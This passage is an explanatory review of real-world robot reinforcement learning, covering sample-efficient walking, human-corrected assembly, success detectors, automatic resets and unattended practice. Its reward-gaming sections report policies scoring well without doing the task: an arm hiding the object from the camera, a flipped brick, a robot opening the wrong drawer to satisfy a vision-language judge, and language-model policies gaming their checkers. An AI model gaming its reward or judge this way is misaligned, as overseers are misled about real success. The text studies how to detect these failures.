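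Four years later, in *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) cut the practice time to 20 minutes on the A1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors. It learned to walk on foam tiles, a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, starting from scratch each time. The team combined an existing algorithm with faster code, which updated the critic 20 times between commands on a laptop, and standard techniques that keep a critic stable under so many updates. They also restricted each joint to a narrow range around a normal standing pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without that restriction.

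A robot can also learn a dynamics model, which predicts what its actions will do, and practise inside it. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports that a program called PILCO used this method to learn to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from a handful of trials, totalling 17.5 seconds of movement. That is very little data, but the state of a cart and pole can be described with four numbers, while a camera picture contains many thousands.

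Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, extended the idea to more complicated robots. Their network compresses the sensor readings into a short code and learns to predict how the code will change. An actor and a critic then train on predicted sequences of 16 steps, thousands at a time. An A1 that started on its back, with no one resetting it, learned to roll over in five minutes, to stand about 20 minutes later, and to walk after an hour. When the team began knocking it over with a pole, the robot adapted within ten minutes. The predictions were sometimes wrong, as when a motionless orange ball turned green in one sequence.

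| | Robot | Steps | Practice | Help with falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | 160,000 | 2 hours | People reset the robot |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | 20,000 | 20 minutes | A ready-made policy stood the robot up |
| Wu and colleagues | A1 | 72,000 | 1 hour | None, the robot had to learn to get up |

These times aren't enough to rank the methods. Wu and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic on their A1, and with the same hour of training it learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. Smith and colleagues used an algorithm closely related to soft actor-critic on the same type of robot and had it walking in a third of the time. The restricted joints, the extra critic updates and the get-up policy probably explain more of this difference than whether the robot had a dynamics model.

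### Learning with a person's corrections

A robot learning to walk can be rewarded for any forward movement. Assembly is harder, because a robot inserting a memory card into a computer gets no reward until the card is in, and it could try random movements all day without succeeding. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a person step in and help. They called the system HIL-SERL, and the work later appeared in Science Robotics.

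To train the success detector, a person first steers the robot through the task about ten times, which gives roughly 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of anything else. A network then learns to tell them apart. This takes about five minutes, and the detector is usually more than 95% accurate. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising with an actor-critic method.

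During practice, the person watches and can take over at any moment using a 3D mouse. The computer stores the demonstrations and corrections in one dataset, and everything that happened during practice, including the corrections, in another. Each round of training draws equally from both, so a small number of demonstrations and corrections still supply half the training data after an hour of practice. Early on, the person takes over often and for long stretches. Later, short corrections are enough, and by the end the robot works alone.

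After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task. The team compared it with a policy trained by imitation on the same number of practice episodes and a comparable number of corrections. A person can't usefully take over mid-swing in the whip and pan tasks, so for those the imitation policy learned from demonstrations instead, 50 for the whip and 200 for the pan.

| Task | Training | Imitation: success | Imitation: time | HIL-SERL: time |
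|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Mount a car dashboard part (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Hand over an object (two arms) | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
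| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | not reported | not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

The robot also learned the three steps of assembling an IKEA shelf, with one to two hours of training for each. It then assembled the whole shelf in all ten attempts, while the imitation policies succeeded once.

These are very strong results, despite two caveats. The training time of 1 to 2.5 hours that Luo and colleagues advertise leaves out the timing belt, and 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 97%. Neither comes close to explaining the gap between 29% and 100%. The gain in speed also makes sense, because discounting rewards a fast success more than a slow one, whereas imitation doesn't train a policy to be faster than the person it copies.

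The team tested three of the tasks with parts of the system removed. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on the pan. Corrections therefore seem essential for precise work where parts touch and unnecessary for a quick, practised swing, though the evidence comes from only three tasks.

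The tests took place at fixed workstations, where starting positions varied only within a set area. The robots coped when someone moved the computer's circuit board or forced a gripper open, but the team didn't test them in unstructured surroundings or under large variations. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that HIL-SERL and its successors don't explicitly deal with changes in what the camera sees. One of Wu and colleagues' arms had learned at night to move a soft object between bins. When the light changed at sunrise, its performance collapsed, and it needed about five more hours of practice to recover.

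Much of the later research tries to make better use of the person's time. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) points out that even experts give poor corrections in some situations, so a robot shouldn't rely on all of them equally. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies a related problem. When a person fixes a robot's mistake and the attempt succeeds, existing methods credit every step alike, including the mistake. *UniIntervene* (2026) hands most of the interventions to a second program, which detects when the robot is making no progress and steers it back to a more promising position. It reports 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher success rate than earlier systems.

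### How the learning itself goes wrong

The max in the update target biases it upward. Suppose ten possible actions are all truly worth 0.5, and the network's estimates are each off by about 0.1 in a random direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average. The computer uses that number in the target for the previous step, where another max picks out another overestimate, so the exaggeration can spread backwards through the whole task.

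Overestimation is worst for actions the robot hasn't tried. A practising robot corrects such errors by trying the action, but a network that learns only from stored attempts can't. This is probably part of why 28,000 fresh attempts improved QT-Opt so much. Kalashnikov and colleagues compare these attempts to hard negatives.

A common remedy is to keep two estimates and use the lower one. In QT-Opt, the value of the next situation is

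$$V(s') = \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s', a')$$

so the first estimate chooses the action, and an exaggerated value gets through only if the second estimate exaggerates it too. With stored attempts alone, this change raised grasp success from 63% to 81%, more than any other single change the team tested on the real robots.

People can also cause overestimation. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over from the robot for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training. The situation just before the takeover then seems to lead to success, even though the robot couldn't have succeeded from there by itself.

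Sparse reward causes a less obvious failure. If the robot never succeeds, every target is zero or slightly negative, and the network has nothing to learn from. Even when success is possible, learning can start very slowly. A robot arm that Wu and colleagues trained to move balls from one bin to another practised for two hours before it began to improve. It received a reward of 1 for grasping a ball, −1 for dropping it in the same bin, and 10 for dropping it in the other. Two other algorithms, one of them on-policy, only learned to pick balls up and drop them in the same bin. Discounting gives this cycle a slightly positive return, because the penalty comes later than the reward. Wu and colleagues suspect that both algorithms needed more practice than the team could give them.

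Training can also become unstable because the network helps produce its own targets. Raising one estimate raises the targets for the steps before it, and changing the network's output for one situation also changes its output for similar ones. To prevent this, researchers usually calculate targets from an older or averaged copy of the network that changes slowly. The second copy in QT-Opt lagged about 6,000 updates behind the first.

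Finally, small changes in settings can determine whether a robot learns at all. Smith and colleagues found that their simulated A1 was unstable when its joints had too little damping and couldn't reach the target speed when they had too much. In their first experiments on the real robot, it learned to dive onto its head because the speed reward was badly defined. Published practice times usually cover only the final run, after the researchers have found settings that work. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate that tuning the older version of their algorithm was equivalent to collecting ten times the data. More encouragingly, Wu and colleagues used identical settings on four different robots.

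### Choosing a method

When a single decision determines the result, as in picking loose items from a bin, predicting the outcome usually works better than reinforcement learning. It avoids most of the problems above because its labels are recorded outcomes, not the network's own estimates. Reinforcement learning is worth the added difficulty when objects must be moved first, when they slip or roll, or when the robot must recover from its own mistakes.

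An off-policy method such as QT-Opt suits an organisation with several robots and a large, varied store of past attempts. QT-Opt used 580,000 grasps, which few other organisations could collect. For a legged robot that can survive falling over, an actor-critic method with restricted joint movements is a good starting point and needs less than an afternoon of practice. A learned dynamics model makes most sense when real attempts are much more expensive than computing. If a few sensor readings describe the whole system, a method such as PILCO may need only seconds of data.

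Of the methods here, HIL-SERL has the best published results for precise assembly at a fixed station, but it requires someone to watch the robot for a few hours. It may not always be needed, since the imitation policy pressed the cable into its clip 95% of the time, which is enough for a workshop that can tolerate one failure in twenty.

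## Telling the robot whether it succeeded

All these methods learn from a record of which attempts worked, so someone or something has to judge every attempt. Sensors in the gripper can do this for picking things up, though not for tasks like folding a shirt. After the lift, a computer reads how far apart the fingers stopped or how hard they are pressing. This check takes almost no extra effort, but it shows only that something is between the fingers, not whether it is the right object. It can also miss a thin object, which can leave the fingers nearly closed, as if they were empty.

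People, and recently coding agents, also write programs that compare photographs taken before and after the attempt. These programs can detect thin objects and can be used for other tasks, such as clearing a table. The camera must stay still and the arm must move out of view, and a shadow or an object that merely rolled can be counted as a success.

To measure the accuracy of either check, a person has to judge a sample of attempts and compare their verdicts with the check's. In QT-Opt's final test, three of the 28 recorded failures turned out to be successes. If the other 686 attempts really succeeded, the automatic check missed only three of 689 successes. But any false successes would be among those 686, so finding them would require reviewing those attempts as well as the recorded failures.

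HIL-SERL's quickly trained detector was a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into successes and failures. Unlike a gripper sensor, it can judge whether a memory card is in its slot. But it is unreliable on scenes unlike its training pictures, and the robot creates such scenes as it practices. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can learn to reach situations that the classifier has never seen and wrongly labels as successes. How serious this problem is depends strongly on which failures the training pictures include.

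People can judge almost any task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At five seconds each, a person could have labelled all 50,000 of Pinto and Gupta's grasps in 69 hours, a tenth of the time the robot took to make them.

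Simulated robots make attempts much faster than anyone can watch, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the answers. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it gives to two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the answers. With 900 answers, less than an hour's work, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. To measure the quality of human answers, the team compared them with perfect ones computed from the true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers were usually between half as efficient and equally efficient.

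### Why 95% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a robot succeeds on 8% of its attempts, like Pinto and Gupta's random grasper, and its detector correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 80 succeed, and the detector accepts 76 of them. It also accepts 46 of the 920 failures, so 76 of the 122 recorded successes, or 62%, are real. With the same detector, that share is much higher once the robot is good at the task.

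| True success rate | Success rate the detector reports | Recorded successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 8% | 12.2% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 99.4% |

Recognising more of the successes hardly helps. A detector that caught all 80 would raise the share of recorded successes that are real from 62% to 63%. To reach 95%, it would have to correctly reject 99.6% of the failures. Early in practice, it therefore often makes sense to set a strict threshold and lose some real successes. A detector that catches only half the real successes but accepts just one failure in 200 would record 40 real successes and about five false ones.

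### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model is a network trained on pictures and text that can answer questions about images. A team can give it the robot's instruction and a video of the attempt, then ask whether the robot did the task. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such judge at about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding the cost of preparing the video and running the service. The judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by one model of robot arm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

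Such scores may not carry over to other robots and tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of the models.

| Model | Purpose | Average | Assembly with close contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69% | 54% |
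| Guardian | Detecting robot failures | 63% | 53% |
| RoboReward-8B | Scoring robot attempts | 62% | 50% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Detecting robot failures | 51% | 50% |

If the best model correctly identified 77% of successes and 77% of failures, only about 23% of the recorded successes in the 8% example would be real. The panel didn't include the largest models of 2026, which may do better.

All five specialised detectors scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the gaps were tiny. Guardian scored 85% and 74% on the two collections its developers had made, but averaged 60% on the rest. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, on a test set in which 80% of the attempts were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

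The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. They also seem to mistake failures for successes more often than the reverse. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's written reasoning described the apple as clearly inside the bowl. This pattern is plausible but unmeasured, because the team read only a small share of the errors and had no fixed procedure for doing so.

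Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026; not the DayDreamer team) tried to train better judges in *Large Reward Models*. They made three models from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. The first picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, the second rates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third judges whether the task is complete. The training data came from 24 collections of video and needed no new human labels, because the team used time as a stand-in for progress. A frame 30% of the way through a recording counted as 30% done.

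The extra training barely changed the completion judge's accuracy, which went from 69.2% to 69.4%. The progress ratings improved more, with the share within 0.2 of the label rising from 42% to 51%. When a policy practised in simulation with these ratings as its reward, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9%. Practising with the simulator's true reward raised it to 60.7%. Each result comes from one trained policy, and repeated tests of the same policy varied by two or three points, so the gain could be luck. Practising with the sum of the three rewards gave 55.3%, about the same as without practice.

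A real robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and a model rated the progress in up to ten frames of each attempt. The policy then trained on extra copies of the best attempts, the opening parts of some others, and none of the worst. Wu and colleagues compared their progress model with the original Qwen model, using 60 test trials per task.

| Task | Before | After, original model | After, trained model |
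|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The tissue result is far too large to be luck. With the trained model, the other three gains were 7 to 11 trials out of 60, so each could be partly luck, though all three point the same way. The drawer result shows that inaccurate ratings can make a robot worse. After one round of learning from the original model's ratings, the robot succeeded less than half as often as before.

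### How learning makes the errors worse

Suppose that in 40 of the 46 false successes in the 8% example, the fingers close in front of the object and the camera picture looks like a grasp. If the robot then copies its recorded successes in proportion, its next 122 attempts contain 76 real successes, 40 of these false grasps and six other failures. The detector hasn't changed, but it now catches only six of the 46 failures, or 13%. The measured success rate is 92%, while the true rate is 62%.

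The detector accepts every false grasp but only 95% of the real ones, so a robot that keeps increasing its recorded score will gradually use the false grasp more often. This happens faster if the false grasp is also easier to perform.

Random errors do less harm than errors a robot can learn to exploit, because no behaviour reliably triggers them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the same problem in language models, describes an experiment in which flipping the labels on up to 40% of the questions usually only slowed or weakened learning, though one model collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, the policy found answers that its judge wrongly accepted, most of them empty, and training collapsed in five of ten runs.

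A mediocre judge can still provide useful rewards for training. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy inside predicted video, with GPT-4o as the only source of reward. On a real robot, success at putting a toy eggplant in a sink rose from 4% to 72%, while success at closing a drawer stayed at 62%. GPT-4o may also be better at judging this sort of task than its 69% average suggests.

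### Reward gaming

Reward gaming is behaviour that scores well on the reward without doing what its designer wanted. Perhaps the best-known robot case is a simulated arm that was supposed to grasp an object. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging the video thought it had succeeded. The example comes from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), though writers often credit it to the paper by Christiano and colleagues about the same work. The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth.

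A written reward can fail in a similar way. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm earned part of its reward for grasping the brick, which counted as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table. The team thought the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. In one version, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over, presumably because that raised the point high enough.

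Clear cases of physical robots gaming their rewards during practice seem to be scarce. The A1 that learned to dive onto its head is one, although the fault was in a speed reward, not a success detector. In the DayDreamer experiments, two algorithms settled on picking up balls and dropping them back in the same bin, but they may have just needed more practice. Cases may be scarce because physical robots make fewer attempts, which gives them less chance to discover a trick, or because few people have looked. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the programs that judge robots, describes research on how far a policy can optimize a learned judge's score before the score stops tracking the task as "largely undeveloped" in robotics. Evidence that a reward model resists gaming usually comes from the team that built it.

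Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, come closest to filling the gap in *CriticHack*. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran some of them on a physical arm. One group of policies got its reward from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimated the chance of success from eight frames, and another got its reward from the simulator's true measure of success.

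| | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before practice | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Simulation, Robometer's reward | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulation, true reward | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Physical robot, before practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Physical robot, Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Physical robot, true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer's reward, the physical robot opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 10% before. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

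A team could easily miss this, because the success rate also went up and Robometer looked accurate, scoring a success above a failure in 85% of pairs. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure was 54%, close to chance. Most of the other failures were easy to recognise because the robot made little progress.

The mathematics explains why both outcomes grow. Suppose training maximises the reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy then changes the frequency $p$ of each attempt according to its reward $r$:

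$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\; e^{r/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. At the start, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer attempts and about 0.18 to other failures. As a rough calculation, give every attempt the average score of its group and set $\beta$ to 0.5, which produces changes of about the right size. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the other failures. Real successes score highest throughout. A kind of failure only has to beat the average to become more common.

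### Dense and sparse rewards

A sparse reward comes only when the task is done, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress. Popov and colleagues compared four rewards on the full stacking task, with both bricks starting on the table.

| The arm earned a reward for | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Stacking | Nothing |
| Grasping and stacking | To grasp, slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | To grasp sooner, but not to stack |
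| All three, plus getting closer at every step | The whole task |

The sparse reward failed because random movements almost never stack a brick. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports that sparse rewards were also mostly ineffective with a many-fingered hand.

Dense rewards can also cause problems. In another of Popov's failures, the arm wouldn't stack the brick because it would stop earning the grasping reward before it started earning the stacking one. Holding the brick earned 0.25 per step, and a finished stack earned 1 per step. With 100 steps left, holding the brick would earn 25 and stacking it immediately would earn 100. If a failed stack earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average than holding only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, which it doesn't early in training.

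Researchers can often keep the sparse reward and make success easier to reach. Popov and colleagues started some attempts partway through the task, at points taken from the runs of an already trained policy. The arm then learned from the sparse reward alone in a million steps of practice, compared with almost ten million for the dense reward from the normal start. HIL-SERL used demonstrations and corrections to make success easier to reach in precise assembly.

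Some algorithms also need a mixture of successes and failures. Sharma and colleagues ran attempts in groups of eight and scored each attempt against its group's average, so a group of eight failures provided nothing to learn from. At a 5% success rate, two groups in three would contain only failures. They had to add partial rewards for this reason when they trained a comparison policy in an ordinary simulator.

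A sparse reward is the better default when demonstrations, corrections or easier starting positions can produce early successes, because it gives the robot fewer ways to earn reward without doing the task. But it is only as reliable as the detector that judges success, and Robometer's reward in the drawer test was also only an estimate of final success. A team that needs a dense reward should measure the robot's success separately, since a rising reward may only mean that the robot has become better at one step, such as holding a brick.

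### Catching false successes

The most direct remedy is to combine checks that fail for different reasons. If two detectors each accept 5% of failures and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% of failures get past both. In the 8% example, 97% of the recorded successes would then be real, but the two checks together would miss about one success in ten. For grasping, the errors of a camera and a gripper sensor are nearly unrelated, because a hand that blocks the camera's view produces no force between the fingers.

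Extra cameras and extra models help less than one might hope. In one recording that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, one camera made a bunch of grapes look as if it was in the gripper, but two others clearly showed it on the table. Gemma had all three views and still judged the attempt a success. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome helped about as much, raising Gemini's score from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Four of the collections also include force or sound recordings, which might help in judging contact, but the test used only pictures.

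A team can also keep some judges out of training. *No Free Checker* proposes scoring the same attempts with the judge that supplied the reward and with several held-out judges. If only the training judge's score has risen, the policy has probably learned to satisfy that judge. This won't catch a mistake that all the judges share, such as a bias towards rating attempts as successful.

Luo and colleagues describe a check that can be run before training. Someone runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object, and sees whether the reward model scores them above the attempts they would replace. In a task where the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone, the check flagged one of three arrangements. After training, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%, and never in the other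 two. The check was right in all nine of their studies, but all nine were about wrong-object failures, and the check can't find a kind of failure that nobody thought to label.

When a team finds false successes, it can add them to the detector's training data as hard negatives. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* does this during practice, by asking the user about a modest number of attempts. The timing matters because the robot's mistakes change as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. For robots that practise in simulation, Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, their program puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back where it started,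 redraws the pictures and has Robometer score the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer then scores below the average attempt (0.19 against 0.27), and the physical robot made that mistake in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%.

Every team should have someone regularly watch a random sample of the recorded successes. In the 8% example, 38% of these are false, so 20 videos would almost certainly expose the problem. Watching 100 five-second videos takes less than ten minutes, and if they all show real successes, the share of false ones is probably below 3%. The person needs a better view than the detector had, or a hand blocking the camera will cause both to make the same mistake. The result applies only to the policy that made those attempts, so the checks have to continue as long as the robot keeps learning.

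## Resetting the scene and running without an attendant

A success detector lets a robot score its own attempts, but the next attempt can't start until the scene is reset. If someone has to put a block back every minute, the robot can practise only while that person is there. Resets therefore often limit the number of attempts more than the robot's speed does.

An automatic reset has to be extremely reliable, because a single failure can leave the robot stuck. If an attempt and its reset together take a minute, a robot running unattended for eight hours overnight depends on all 480 resets working.

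| Resets that leave the robot stuck | Average time until it needs help | Chance of getting through the night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 minutes | practically none |
| 1 in 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 hours | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 days | 95% |

A robot whose resets work 99% of the time would spend most of the night standing idle.

### People, bins and fixtures

Many teams have a person reset the scene. Ibarz and colleagues describe two such projects. In one, a person put a hockey puck back within reach of the robot's stick. In the other, the Minitaur walking experiment, someone carried the robot back whenever it reached the end of its five-metre workspace. Both projects stopped because the people doing the resets developed back pain, and each ended with a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 attempts.

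Grasping robots have made hundreds of thousands of attempts because a bin does most of the resetting. Its raised walls keep objects within reach, and a short script opens the gripper above the bin, then returns the arm to its starting position. The object lands somewhere new each time, so the robot also practices on varied placements. This setup let one person look after all seven QT-Opt robots, which ran around the clock.

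A second arm or robot can also reset the scene. The two-armed PR2 robot learned to put a block into a shape-sorting cube with its right arm while its left arm held the cube and moved it to a new position between attempts. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a project in which a separate robot picked up the balls that a robotic hand had dropped.

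Each of these arrangements suits one task, and someone has to design it. For many tasks the reset is as hard as the task itself. A robot that practises screwing a cap onto a bottle has to unscrew it before every new attempt, and one that practises pouring has to get the liquid back into the jug.

### A second policy that undoes the first

When resetting the scene takes a skill of its own, such as unscrewing a cap, the robot can learn that skill too. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return everything to the starting state. Each has its own reward, but both learn from the same recorded steps.

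The reset policy's Q-function also provides a warning. Suppose the reset reward is 1 if the scene is back to normal and 0 otherwise. Then $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ estimates the probability that the robot can still get back to the start after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Before every forward action, the computer checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min}$$

and if so, it cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot won't push a puck towards the edge of the table if that leaves only a 30% chance of getting it back. This works like a safety filter, except that the robot learns the limit from experience, and the limit loosens as the robot gets better at resetting. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the program asks a person to reset the scene.

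The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the robot needs them most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 value networks and cancelled an action if any estimate fell below the threshold. In a test with only one network, the robot failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

All the experiments were simulated. In one, an arm had to push a puck to a target without knocking it out of reach. It learned somewhat more slowly than an arm that got a manual reset after every attempt, but it eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. In another, a robot learned to run along the top of a cliff. Here the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned a higher reward, probably because the robot spent less time at the bottom waiting for help.

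The right level of caution depends on how burdensome a manual reset is. In the puck task, where Q-values ran from 0 to 100, raising the threshold to 80 cut manual resets by a third with almost no loss of reward. Letting the reset policy try several times before the program called for help reduced them further. With one try, the arm needed 64% fewer manual resets than with a reset after every attempt. With four tries, the number fell by another factor of 2.5, to about 14% of the original, but the reward also fell by up to a quarter. Extra tries waste time when the puck is out of reach.

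The two policies can also swap roles. To teach a robot to insert a peg, the team started with the peg already in the hole. The forward policy pulled it out and the reset policy put it back. Early in training, the computer cancelled the pull when the peg was barely out, so the first insertions were easy. As the reset policy improved, the computer cancelled the pull later, when the peg was further away. The robot learned to insert the peg this way, while one that practised only insertion, with someone removing the peg after every attempt, never improved.

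Several problems remain on a physical robot. The robot can't learn to avoid a cliff until it has gone over one, or over something similar. The method also treats all manual resets alike, though a broken wine glass is worse than a block that slid off the table. And in simulation, a program can check whether a reset worked by reading the puck's exact position. A real robot needs a second detector for this, which can mistakenly report that a reset worked, and then the next attempt starts from the wrong place.

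### Practising without resets

The simplest approach is to skip the resets and let the robot start each attempt where the last one ended. This can fail even when the robot can't lose the object it is handling. Eysenbach and colleagues tried it with a simulated robot that had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the robot earned the full reward by keeping it there, so it hardly practised catching. When the team started the robot with the ball hanging below the cup, it couldn't catch the ball.

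Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of resets on a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a set position. When the hand was given the object's exact position, it needed about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without them to reach a target score during practice. When it was given camera images instead, it needed 800,000 steps with resets and never reached the score without them.

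Even the 500,000 figure is too favourable, because the object stayed near the goal during practice. This made the practice score good, but the policy did badly when the team tested it from other positions. A rising success rate during practice without resets may only mean that the robot is no longer practising the difficult cases.

A reset policy fixes part of this problem, but it usually aims for one starting state, so the robot may learn to succeed only from there. Ibarz and colleagues also point out that some tasks have no starting state that is safe to return to. For example, a self-driving car generally can't reverse to where it set off. Zhu and colleagues wanted the starting positions to be as varied as possible, so they replaced the reset policy with one that disturbs the scene. The main policy tries to reach the goal for a fixed number of steps, then the disturbing policy runs for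 the same number, and the two keep alternating.

The disturbing policy earns its reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. To measure unfamiliarity, the computer feeds each camera image $s$ to a network $f$ with fixed random settings and trains a second network $\hat f$ to predict the output. The reward is the prediction error,

$$r_{\text{novel}}(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

which is small for images like those the second network has trained on and larger for new ones.

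The team tested this on a real three-fingered hand with a camera as its only source of information about the object. For each task, people first spent less than an hour collecting 200 pictures of the finished result, and a classifier learned to compare the hand's results with them. Left alone, the robot then learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target in about five hours, and to slide beads along a rod to within 2 centimetres of their targets in about 17 hours. (A caption in the paper's main text swaps the two times, but the detailed results support the times given here.) The policies succeeded from nearly all of the eight starting positions in each test, but failed from most of them without the disturbing policy. In a later test on the beads, the success rate was above 80%, compared with 10% for random movements.

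These results show that a robot can practise for most of a day without help, but both tasks made this easier. The valve turns on a fixed axis and the beads can't leave the rod, so the hand couldn't lose them. The team tested the method with a loose object only in simulation, inside a box 30 centimetres wide.

A mobile robot can drive after an object that rolls away. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, built ReLMM, a learning system that trained a robot to pick things up from the floor of a room. The robot first practised grasping, then learned to navigate and grasp together in about 40 hours without supervision. Its grasping results supplied the reward for navigation, and it explored more where its grasping network's predictions were uncertain.

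*Fully autonomous real-world reinforcement learning with applications to mobile manipulation* (Orbik, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later article by part of the team, compares ReLMM with a hand-written controller. The controller was good at finding balled-up white socks but kept heading for the white pattern on a carpet. ReLMM started out worse but eventually collected the objects faster. The article gives no success rates, so the size of the difference is unclear.

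Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, gave Boston Dynamics' Spot a cycle of goals. Reaching one goal puts the robot in position to start on the next, which prevents it from staying where it has already succeeded. Spot averaged 80% success on four tasks, three to four times the rate of existing methods. People still had to walk the robot around first so that it could build a map.

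### What goes wrong in long runs

Objects end up where the robot can't reach them, and the robot may not detect this. Ibarz and colleagues say it is hard to tell from an image that an object has fallen out of the bin. If no program checks for this, a robot can spend a whole night recording failed grasps in an empty bin.

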